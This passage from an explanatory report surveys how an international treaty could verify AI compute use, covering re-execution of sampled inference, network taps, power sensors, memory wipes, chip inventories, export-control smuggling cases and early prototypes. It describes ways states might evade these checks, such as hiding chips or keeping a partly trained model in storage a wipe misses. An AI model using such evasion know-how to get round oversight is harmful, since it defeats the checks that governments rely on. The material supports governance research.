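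The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If one honest record in a thousand failed to reproduce, a verifier making 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of at least one false alarm. Sampling on this scale therefore requires re-execution to be extremely reliable at reproducing honest records.

### Can anyone repeat a computation exactly?

The usual objection is that AI chips do not always give the same answer twice. A chip rounds its result after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Rounding to three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. AI chips add up many numbers in parallel, in an order that can depend on the chip type, the software and the number of requests they are processing together. Companies also change their software often. Cankaya found that moving between two versions of Nvidia's software libraries changed a model's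 internal values by 1–5%. *OVIG* (2026), which concerns training, argues that exact replay is difficult in systems optimised for speed, and that fixing this can raise costs or change the training itself.

A verifier that accepted approximate matches would leave part of every output unchecked. But Cankaya argues that most of the variation isn't random. In tests on several kinds of Nvidia chip, repeated runs gave exactly the same numbers when they used the same chip type, software versions, weights, division of work between chips and batch size (the number of requests processed together). Only the batch size changes from moment to moment during inference, and logging it adds one number per step. The exceptions were a few compressed models whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived. Switching to a different routine fixed this for one of these models.

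A software update does not prevent re-execution as long as the prover records the version and the verifier can still run it. In *EigenAI* (2026), a system for checking paid inference, each request specifies the exact software package, chip type, driver version and random seeds. Verifying a treaty this way would require an archive of every version that a company had used, including its private code. Keeping that archive would be a considerable burden, and it would be an attractive target for theft.

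The verifier may not need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding on four types of Nvidia chip, and tested it on a model with 4 billion parameters. In one part of the model, the program reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. Imitating a chip is slow, but on Cankaya's figures about 30 server processors could make the 3,200 checks in a day. Ten times as many checks on much longer texts would need several thousand processors. *ReplayAudit* cites another system, Hawkeye, which also reproduces Nvidia's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor.

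Developers can also choose software that always adds numbers in the same order. Cankaya reports that one earlier set of such routines reduced a system's speed by about 20%, while the Chinese company DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for the routines in its V4 model. Where exact replay remains impractical, *OVIG* proposes comparing the changes training makes to the weights, allowing for differences that the hardware would cause even if nobody cheated.

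For inference, these replies largely answer the objection in principle. However, the tests used publicly available models and software, and the imitation covered a small model of a simpler design than most frontier models, so the results may not apply to a company's own production system. The case is weaker for training, which Cankaya did not test. Some common training routines add numbers in an unpredictable order, although DeepSeek's practice suggests that developers can avoid these routines.

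### Telling training from inference by the volume of data

Inspectors might be able to tell what kind of program is running from the amount of data it needs, without knowing exactly what it does. A model with a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens needs about 17 bits, or just over two bytes, to specify each token, so a million tokens of text take up about 2 megabytes. If the verifier already holds a commitment to the model and its software, reproducing the inference requires only this text and a few settings.

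Suppose the prover had to be able to reproduce each piece of work from no more than 20 megabytes of new data. That would be enough for a conversation of ten million tokens, but training on a trillion tokens would need about 2 terabytes of text, which is 100,000 times the limit, and frontier developers now train on tens of trillions. A developer could not get around the limit by dividing the run into conversation-sized pieces, because each step of training starts from the weights that the previous step produced. For a model with a trillion weights of two bytes each, those weights are another 2 terabytes.

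*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a verification method based on this difference. Its central claim is that inference naturally splits into small, independent pieces and that frontier training cannot, even with algorithms designed to pass verification. If this is right, a data centre could prove that all its work is in small pieces without revealing what the work is. The gap between inference and training is narrower for models that take in video, because video needs far more data than text. A data limit also wouldn't stop light fine-tuning, which may use no more text than a long conversation.

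A cruder method is to limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to the outside. In ordinary large-scale training, such groups constantly exchange adjustments to the model's weights. An outside connection of 10 megabytes a second could carry about 5 million tokens of text a second, but one full set of adjustments to a trillion weights, at one byte each, would take more than a day. A thousand such exchanges would take more than three years.

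Scher and Thiergart regard limiting communication between chips as one of the more promising methods because it needs only small changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code. But it relies on the assumption that training needs a lot of communication, which MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* says newer training methods could undermine. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also lists limits on chips' speed, how fast they can read memory and the numerical precision of their calculations.

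### Power, memory, attestation and interviews

A verifier could combine re-execution with several other kinds of evidence, which differ in what they can detect and how much of the prover's business they expose.

| Method | What it can detect | What it leaves uncertain | Secrets it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-execution of samples | False records, wrong models, forbidden training | Work that nobody recorded | Weights, code and conversations, if the sealed machines leak |
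| Data and communication limits | Work that needs too much data, or connections faster than the rules allow | What the permitted work is for | Very little beyond the volume of traffic |
| Power and current sensors | Activity that the records do not explain | Which model is running, and why | How busy the site is, and perhaps the type of work |
| Memory challenges | Undeclared data stored on a machine | What the chip does between challenges | Very little, if the test uses random data |
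| On-chip attestation | Software or models that differ from the declaration | Whether the chip itself is honest | Whatever the chip logs, if an attacker defeats its protections |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden purposes, false records, other sites | Whether people are telling the truth | Anything the staff know |

A chip's power use varies with the kind of work it does. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measured the current flowing into an Nvidia H200 to compare it with the declared work. Scher and Thiergart doubt that such measurements alone could reliably classify work that a state is trying to hide. They think reliable classification might become feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, because inspectors could then measure known tasks and use them as examples.

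Power readings may be more useful for accounting. Baker and colleagues propose re-running a sample of the declared work, adding up the computing that all the declared work would have required, and comparing that sum with the total estimated from the sensors. A site running 10,000 H100s for 30 days uses 7.2 million chip-hours. If verified work accounts for 97% of them, 216,000 remain unexplained. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, that is enough for about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ for a training run. The verifier would have to carry the unexplained hours forward, because a second month like the first would bring the total above the limit.

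Memory challenges test what a machine is storing. The verifier asks for a random piece of the data the machine should be storing and times the response, since fetching the data from elsewhere takes longer. The verifier can also order the machine to fill its whole memory with random data, then check samples of that data. If the data fills all the space, nothing else can be stored there, so the test also erases any partly trained model. Wiping a group of servers would take tens of minutes for their working memory and hours for their solid-state drives, and the servers could not serve customers during that time.

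With on-chip attestation, a protected area of the chip signs a statement about which code and model the chip is running. *Beyond Training* (2026) classes this as a near-term option for inference. The hardware already exists but still has to be built into the services that customers use, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents such a service. A national regulator might find attestation good enough, but a rival state would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, its suppliers and whoever holds the signing keys. Baker and colleagues say on-chip features offer the clearest view of what a chip is doing, but states may need to replace insecure chips before they can rely on those features.

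Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology and have precedents in other fields. An interviewer could ask several engineers separately what a cluster did last month and compare their answers with the records. People can also explain a project's purpose, which power readings and hashes do not reveal. How well these methods work depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Engineers also know trade secrets, so Baker and colleagues suggest keeping whistleblower reports narrow and confidential. They regard methods based on people as the most readily available.

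### What could the verifier learn?

Re-execution gives strong evidence because the sealed machines have access to everything, including the weights, the code and customers' conversations. The weights are the easiest of these to protect because they are so large. If the sealed room leaked 1,000 bits a second, a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take about 250 years to get out. But a page describing a new training method, at perhaps 3,000 characters or 24,000 bits, would take 24 seconds. So a design that protects the weights well may still leak valuable ideas, which a rival with enough chips could use.

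Failures can reveal information too. If the verifier deliberately makes its computer disagree with the prover's, no output leaves the room, but the missing result still conveys one bit. Cankaya therefore suggests that the parties agree in advance how often such faults may happen before they investigate.

How much access inspectors need also depends on the rule. The sealed machines only need to identify the model to enforce a list of approved models, but limits on automated AI research require something to judge the purpose of the work. Cankaya suggests that AI inspectors could do this inside the sealed room and release only a verdict. Both governments would then have to accept software's judgement in cases where human experts might disagree.

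Cryptography might eventually make the sealed room unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof lets the prover show that a statement is true, for instance that a certain model produced a certain answer, without revealing anything else. Such proofs are slow to produce, but the verifier needs them only for a sample. The zkLLM system needs about 800 seconds of chip time per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, so three chips could produce more than 300 proofs a day. Frontier models are much larger and would need more chip time per proof.

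*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents methods for proving inference that take milliseconds, where earlier ones took minutes. One version requires two servers, at least one of which must be honest, which would be hard to guarantee if a single state controlled both. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue that zero-knowledge proofs of training can work at the scale of frontier models, a stronger claim than most of the field makes.

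### Inference-only checks and reinforcement learning

Checks that only confine a site to inference may not slow reinforcement learning much, because this kind of training, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, consists largely of inference. In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an analyst who studied the question for about a week estimates how strict the checks would have to be. Any one of the following would probably make training with current algorithms impractical:

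- proof that declared work accounts for more than 95% of a site's computation or memory
- memory wipes every few minutes
- re-execution precise enough to leave less than 0.01% of the capacity of the site's outputs unverified.

The analyst at first knew of no prototype that met any of these standards and was unsure whether they were feasible. In a later note, the analyst wrote that developers could probably build prototypes at short notice, and that the proof of memory use and the stricter re-execution seemed most workable. These are one person's estimates, and wiping memory every few minutes seems infeasible if a single wipe takes tens of minutes.

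The 95% figure also applies only to this problem. At a site with 100,000 H100s, the unaccounted-for 5% of one month's computing would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is 13 times the draft treaty's limit on a training run, so a verifier enforcing that limit would have to account for more than 99% of the site's work.

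## How would anyone know that no chips are hidden?

A state could carry out a banned training run on undeclared chips even if a verifier could account for every operation at every declared data centre. To rule this out, the verifier would build an inventory of all existing AI chips to check whether any are missing, and search for places where missing chips might be running. The inventory may not show where missing chips went, and the search can also find a site that nobody had reason to suspect.

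### How many hidden chips would matter?

No inventory will be perfect, so the verifier needs to know how many missing chips it can tolerate. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, but during training it never reaches that speed for long, partly because it has to wait for data from other chips. At 40% utilisation, its yearly output is

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

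Ten thousand hidden H100s would therefore need about four years for a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest for which Epoch AI had published an estimate as of September 2025. Developers have probably done larger runs since. Smaller runs would take much less time. The power figures in the table are based on Scher and Thiergart's estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts.

| Hidden H100s | Power | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
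|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 29 days | 8 years | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 3 days | 9–10 months | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 7 hours | 29 days | 5 months |

(Scher and colleagues, in the calculations behind their draft treaty, count all 10¹⁵ operations as useful, so their runs finish 2.5 times sooner.)

If the parties capped training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP, they could tolerate a thousand missing chips for years. Under the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴, a developer could use the same thousand chips to exceed the limit in a month. Baker and colleagues design their verification scheme to catch the use of thousands of chips over several months, and they warn that it would not necessarily catch anything smaller. The scheme might therefore be able to enforce a 10²⁶ cap, but it was not designed for a limit as low as the treaty's. The number of missing chips the parties can tolerate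 will also shrink as better methods let developers do more with each chip.

Ten thousand chips are about 0.05% of the roughly 20 million in existence. Even an inventory that was 99% complete would miss 200,000.

### Building the inventory

Chips are easier to account for than uranium in one respect. Nuclear inspectors have to measure powders and liquids, and small measuring errors add up, but AI chips are separate objects with serial numbers. For any country, the number missing is

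missing = (chips at the last count + chips made + chips imported) − (chips exported + chips destroyed + chips counted now).

The number of chips made comes from factory records. A plant's output depends on the number of silicon wafers it processes, the number of chips on each wafer and the yield, which is the share of chips that work. Inspectors can count wafers, but the yield would be much harder for outsiders to confirm. If a plant processed 30,000 wafers a year with 60 AI chips on each and reported a yield one percentage point too low, 18,000 working chips would be missing from its records. Inspectors could compare the reported output with sales of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

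Customs records show some of where chips go, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes that governments use these records to follow the key components of large AI facilities. Baker and colleagues go further and propose a chain of custody from manufacture to destruction, in which the verifier checks the location and owner of a random sample of chips. People who own only a few chips might be exempt.

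The sample could be fairly small. If somebody had diverted 10,000 chips from a worldwide register of 20 million, a verifier that asked to see 6,000 chips chosen at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one diverted chip, by the same formula that applies to sampling records. But honest owners lose chips too. If they had mislaid one chip in a thousand, the sample would include about six mislaid chips as well as about three diverted ones, and inspectors would have to investigate all nine.

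Inspectors at a declared data centre have to look for undeclared chips as well as check the declared ones. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) points out that extra chips might sit among the declared servers, in areas that supposedly contain none or in secret rooms, and that staff might move chips during an inspection. The paper suggests that inspectors check the building against its design documents and search specifically for undeclared items.

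Between visits, chips could help show where they are. A server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives 5 milliseconds after the challenge is sent shows that the chip is within 500 kilometres of the server. A slow network can only make the chip seem farther away than it is. But the check fails if someone extracts the key and uses it elsewhere, and Baker and colleagues describe the track record of hardware security features as mixed at best. A chip that is disconnected from the network sends no reply, so the regime would need to require owners to produce silent chips for inspection.

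### What smuggling shows about chip accounting

US export controls are the closest thing to a real test of chip accounting. The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so American officials and companies have good reason to track where the chips go, but often they don't know. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he attributed the smuggling to "our customers' customers' customer".

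Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. Founded in 2023, it won Nvidia's approval within four days and became Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* gives the official timeline. The US Commerce Department's monitoring systems flagged possible diversion in 2024, and the department asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials carried out an on-site check.

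Even so, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* attributes this to the New York Times and adds that Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission.

In late November 2026 Bloomberg reported that a Shanghai data centre linked to a former Megaspeed executive held a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from sale to China. Its reporters had identified the chips from serial numbers in Chinese documents. Within days Gigabyte, the Taiwanese firm that built the rack, traced the numbers to a shipment it had made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*.

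The serial numbers made it possible to trace the chips, but only after someone had found them, about a year after the sale. Gigabyte says it had obtained the export permits and a signed promise not to resell the rack to restricted destinations. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) notes that Malaysia has no specific law against re-exporting chips, and that its trade minister has urged Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers.

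Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof that it smuggled chips to China. American prosecutors announced no charges against the company when they confirmed their investigation in November. If the allegations are true, the amounts would matter to a treaty. Tom's Hardware cites an October 2025 investigation that claimed Megaspeed had helped move about $2 billion of Nvidia chips into China. At $30,000 per H100, a price that Baker and colleagues use, this would be about 67,000 chips, enough to complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about seven months. In another case, prosecutors charged a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. If each server held eight chips, a common design, that would be another 7,300 chips.

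These cases may overstate how hard it would be to account for chips under a treaty, because inspectors could enter Chinese data centres with the government's consent. But they include only diversions that somebody discovered, and a government running a secret programme could probably hide chips better than a reseller.

### The November 2026 rule

A company can also use restricted chips without moving them. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies could not buy the most advanced chips but apparently could rent time on them in South-East Asian data centres. A location check would not have detected this, because the chips were where they were supposed to be.

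The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, released a rule on 16 November 2026 that took effect three days later. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around export restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Linked data centres count as one, so a customer cannot avoid the limit by spreading its work across them. Operators that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and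 Brazil, unless the recipient is a qualifying US-headquartered company.

Exporters are expected to keep records of how data centres check who owns or controls their customers. If a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before going ahead, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A treaty verifier would want the same records because they connect chips to the people using them.

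The BIS rule's threshold would be too high for a strict treaty. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts it at about 750 H100s, enough to pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under six weeks at 40% utilisation. The rule also leaves much of the checking to companies that profit from the sales.

A proposal before the Senate would have the Commerce Department track AI chips to prevent diversion, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. The Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which would tighten controls on chip exports, have support from both parties but were still pending in early December. Nvidia has introduced its own technology for detecting smuggled chips, called Fleet Intelligence, which its CEO, Jensen Huang, described in testimony to senators, according to TRT Haber's *Nvidia CEO'su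 Huang, "karmaşık ve geniş" tedarik zincirinin, çip kaçakçılığına zemin hazırladığını* (2026). China would have little reason to trust a tracking system that an American company or agency controlled, so a treaty would need one that both sides could check.

### Chinese-made chips and chips already sold

American tracking would also miss most of the chips China makes for itself, because they cross no border and appear in no foreign sales record. Without access to a Chinese plant, outsiders have to estimate its output from the machines, materials and memory it buys. For a plant making a million chips a year, a 1% error would be 10,000 chips. Inspectors inside the plant could estimate output much more accurately, but only at plants China had declared or foreign intelligence had found.

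Factory records for chips already sold may be good, but inspectors may be unable to trace the chips beyond the first sale. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023. If inspectors could not trace 1% of that year's shipments, nearly 40,000 chips would be missing when the regime began, and nobody could tell how many were hidden and how many were in landfill. A state that expected an agreement could also set chips aside before the first count. This problem should shrink as the old chips fail, but only if controls on new chips keep owners from replacing them.

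### Searching for undeclared sites

Hidden chips need electricity, and nearly all of it turns into heat. For this reason, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* describes infrared imaging as particularly promising, alongside ordinary satellite pictures. It also suggests that states should promise not to interfere with each other's satellites, as the United States and Russia did under the START nuclear treaties.

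A site with 100,000 H100s would be hard to disguise, but one with 10,000 would draw only about 13 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts, and many factories use that much power too. They also note that a state could generate power covertly. The work AI chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, they add, so a site with a given amount of computing power needs less electricity over time and becomes harder to spot.

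False alarms are a serious problem in any such search. Suppose analysts screen 10,000 buildings that use a lot of power, one of which is a hidden data centre. If their test flags a data centre 90% of the time and wrongly flags 5% of other buildings, they would end up with about 500 suspects and a 10% chance that the hidden site was not among them. They would need other evidence to decide which buildings to inspect.

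Analysts may have a better chance of noticing a hidden site during construction than once it is running. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examined whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. They found that satellites would probably not detect the heat from a working site except in shallow, calm water, and that underwater microphones would do only slightly better. Construction would be much easier to spot, because few shipyards and specialised ships can do the work. They concluded that only a state with ample resources could build such a site, at great cost and with long delays, and that hidden sites on land, either underground or disguised as industrial facilities, were more likely.

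Suppliers could also provide leads. Teague and colleagues describe a reference design that needs 292 large network switches for 8,192 chips, so an unexplained order on that scale would be worth asking about. Landlords and power companies also know a good deal about their customers. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reports that a large data-centre company cut ties with Megaspeed's Malaysian unit after the United States blacklisted the unit.

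People who work at a hidden site may be the best source of information about it. Scher and Thiergart think states could use spies, whistleblowers and interviews within a year. A large cluster needs constant attention. Teague and colleagues report that when Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. A secret programme would need technicians to fix such faults, any of whom might reveal the site.

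None of this evidence is likely to prove what is inside a building, so inspectors would eventually have to go and look. Under the draft treaty, the host could veto the visit. A refusal would give the other side some reason to suspect a hidden data centre, but the host might instead be protecting an unrelated military secret.

### Six layers that can fail together

Baker and colleagues propose combining these methods in six "largely independent" layers of verification, each of which should be able to check both declared work and hidden sites on its own. They treat satellite images and public information as supplements. Their paper draws on 18 expert interviews but has not been peer reviewed.

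| Layer | How it would deal with hidden chips | How it could miss them |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips refuse to run work that breaks the rules | Chips that lack the lock, or have a broken one |
| Network taps | Used with sealed servers that refuse forbidden work | Chips that never went into a sealed server |
| Power and other sensors | Used with a chain of custody from the factory | Chips that never entered the register |
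| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report a hidden site | Few people know, and they are loyal |
| Interviews | Staff give inconsistent answers | Few people know, and they lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Few people know, and they communicate carefully |

The claim that the layers are independent is reasonable for declared data centres, since a flaw in a chip's security features need not affect a power meter. It is much weaker for hidden sites, because taps and sensors detect nothing in a building where nobody has installed them. All three technical layers therefore rely on controlling chips before they reach a hidden site, and all three could miss chips from a secret factory or old chips that never came under control. Baker and colleagues concede part of this when they call locked chips "only partly redundant" with other layers, because somebody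 first has to find the factories and perhaps the older clusters, probably with the help of people and satellite images. The three layers based on people share a different weakness, since a small, loyal group could defeat them all. Intelligence agencies are a partial exception because they can also intercept messages and break into computers.

Nobody has measured the real numbers, but an invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose each layer alone has a 50% chance of detecting a hidden site.

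| How the six layers relate | Chance that at least one detects the site |
|---|---|
| All six are independent | 98% |
| In one case in five the site evades all six; otherwise they are independent | 80% |
| The three technical layers succeed or fail together, and so do the three based on people | 75% |
| All six succeed or fail together | 50% |

In the second row, adding layers would never raise the total chance of detection above 80%, because every layer misses the same one case in five. Whether the layers are independent could decide whether a state cheats. In the earlier example, a state that expected lasting military dominance from racing alone would be deterred only if the risk of detection exceeded about 78%. Six independent layers would easily exceed that, but two groups of three would fall just short.

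A state that wanted to cheat would choose the easiest way, so Baker and colleagues treat the whole regime's chance of detecting cheating as roughly that of its weakest part. If inspectors would catch 99% of false declarations but only half of all hidden sites, the state would build a hidden site and face a 50% chance of being caught. It might also combine a little unreported work at declared sites with a few thousand hidden chips, keeping each violation too small to count. To catch such combinations, Baker and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold for each check, for example to half the amount that would count as a violation overall.

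Hidden chips are also more likely to be discovered the longer they have to run. If a site with 10,000 H100s had a 30% chance of discovery each year, it would have a 76% chance of discovery during the four years it needed for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This again assumes independence, here between years. A site that escaped notice in its first year is probably well hidden, so later years would add less to the chance of discovery than the calculation suggests.

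## How soon could such a regime start?

A crude regime could start within weeks of an agreement, because inspectors already know how to count chips and confirm that a building is off. Checking what a running data centre is computing will take longer to set up. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims any expertise, expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that verification tools would let them restart. IFP likewise thinks governments wanting a reliable agreement now would probably need large-scale inspections or shutdowns.

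How soon the better tools could be ready depends mostly on how close they have to get to the chip. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's paper puts inspections first because they need only current technology. The table's figures for software, circuit boards and chips are informal estimates by one writer who has talked to semiconductor companies.

| Tool | Time needed | Source of the estimate | Main obstacle |
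|---|---|---|---|
| Visits, chip counts, cameras | Almost none | MIRI | Getting access to the sites |
| Spies, whistleblowers, interviews | Within a year | Scher and Thiergart | Finding people who know and will talk |
| New software or firmware | 1–2 months | Informal industry estimate | The owner controls the machine |
| A monitoring processor on the circuit board | A few months | Informal industry estimate | Designers must add it before production |
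| Network taps and sealed machines for re-execution | Weeks or months | Cankaya, as a design goal | Nobody has built the whole system |
| Changes to the chip itself | More than 2 years | Informal industry estimate | Long design and production cycles |

### What could begin within weeks

A shutdown is the easiest rule to check. A large site draws so much electricity that a meter on its power line would reveal a restart. Inspectors could also count the chips, look for tampering and leave cameras behind. All this requires the host to let them in, and MIRI notes that the parties would therefore need a tighter and more detailed agreement than for remote checks.

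Companies have begun to accept something similar on a small scale. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI now allows some form of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. But a treaty inspector would need a right to stay, and these evaluators are there only by invitation.

Companies could also start regularly reporting how much of their compute goes to research and how much to customers, with outside auditors checking the figures, as Lifland (2026) proposes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. He argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI, short of switching the chips off, would need such reports, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

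Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, explain how this might work. A company logs every job with details such as its owner, chip type and data. It sorts the jobs into capabilities research, which makes AI more capable, and everything else, and publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It also describes a random sample of the projects it did not count as capabilities research. In their example, a slowdown cuts capabilities research from 66% of the company's computing to 20%.

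Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version could not verify a slowdown, since companies under pressure could mislabel research or do it on outside chips. They think further measures could hold the error to about 6%. That would be small compared with a cut of 46 percentage points, but far too large for the draft treaty's cap on training runs, because 6% of a month's computing on 100,000 H100s is more than 15 times the cap. Audited accounts therefore suit rules about how companies divide their computing, especially within one country, where IFP thinks the threat of legal action might be enough without any new technology.

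### Fitting equipment to existing data centres

Rival states would want evidence that does not depend on the company's own logs. Cankaya designed the taps and sealed machines described earlier to be deployed quickly, and rules out any component that needs a newly designed chip. He also requires that the parts be available off the shelf, that installation take weeks or months, and that the system cost less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. For 100,000 H100s at $30,000 each, those limits are $300 million and $30 million. Nobody has yet shown that a finished system would meet these requirements.

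A first device should be fairly cheap. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that developing a demonstration version of its network gateway would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Producing thousands of reliable ones may be harder. Tapping a fibre splits its light, which weakens the signal, and Cankaya says in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that it is unresolved whether the links inside a cluster would then need amplifiers. He also says that researchers still have to find out whether manufacturers could make enough taps with sufficient bandwidth.

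Software changes can be made to chips at almost any point in production. An extra processor on the circuit board has to be added earlier, but it could do more. For example, it might store hashes of the weights sent to the chip. If the weights kept changing, that would suggest training. According to the informal industry estimate, Nvidia could make software changes for most of its Rubin chips, which began shipping in 2026, and might be able to make board changes for the next generation, Feynman.

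### Waiting for new chips

Changes to the die, the piece of silicon that does the computing, would take longest. By the same estimate, even if Nvidia had immediately accepted a finished design, the first altered dies would have been Feynman chips in 2028. The estimate predates the Rubin launch, and nobody had a finished design. If the work takes more than two years, a project that began in December 2026 would not deliver before 2029.

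A new die would also need stronger protection for its secret key, since MIRI points out that the protections on today's chips were not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker. Even with a new die, the millions of older chips would still be running.

Some researchers would accept the wait and stop chip production in the meantime. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes a proposal that more than two dozen academics published in October 2026. For perhaps ten years, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. Some companies already sell chips specialised for inference, but MIRI warns that a determined state might train on them anyway, so the new chips would have to be designed to prevent training. If production stopped before they were ready, the world would get no new chips for training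 or running large models, unless governments accepted the existing inference chips.

### What engineers have built so far

Perrigo's *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (2026), published in TIME in August, describes a small group of engineers working on technology that could make a slowdown possible. IFP estimates that the group has barely 50 people worldwide, and calls even that figure optimistic. More people work on related problems. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that over 100 researchers and engineers attended a meeting in May on how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems.

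Amodo, the engineering firm with the rack of H200s, is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-execution. It expects such tools to gradually identify work more precisely and resist cheating better. Amodo has also tried wiping a rack's memory, which, by one outside reading of its results, took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes untouched. That is enough to hold fifty copies of a model with a trillion two-byte weights, so a cheater could keep a partly trained model there and resume training after the wipe.

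Anthropic released a different kind of prototype, FlashProve, in November 2026. It generates a zero-knowledge proof that a particular model produced a particular reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an openly available model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. One H100 with 24 processor cores handled about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request was 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checked it in about 17 seconds.

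Producing proofs took 72 to 94 times as long per chip as running the model normally. No company would accept that slowdown for every reply, but one H100, working at 110 tokens a second, could prove a sample of 300 requests in about 47 minutes.

FlashProve does not yet match the way companies run their models, however. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the tests used a version of Maverick that calculates in whole numbers. None of 192 replies from the ordinary version matched the whole-number version's preferred token at every position. A company would have to serve the whole-number version to its customers or accept a looser check that gives less assurance. Anthropic also does not guarantee that the running code matches the protocol it proved secure, and it has announced no plans to use FlashProve in its commercial services. A proof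 about one reply does not show what the company's other chips were doing. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying only that such proofs "could contribute to a toolkit" for verifying a slowdown.

Neither project has shown what happens when a capable opponent attacks a complete system. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month plan to test this. The company will install its equipment on two servers with eight H100s each at a government-funded research institute, alongside the institute's normal work. The equipment is supposed to establish where the chips are, whether the declared jobs match the measurements, and which model is loaded. The institute will then try to defeat it, for example by faking power readings and swapping components. Lucid will not see the test plan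 in advance, and Lucid and the institute have agreed to publish the failures.

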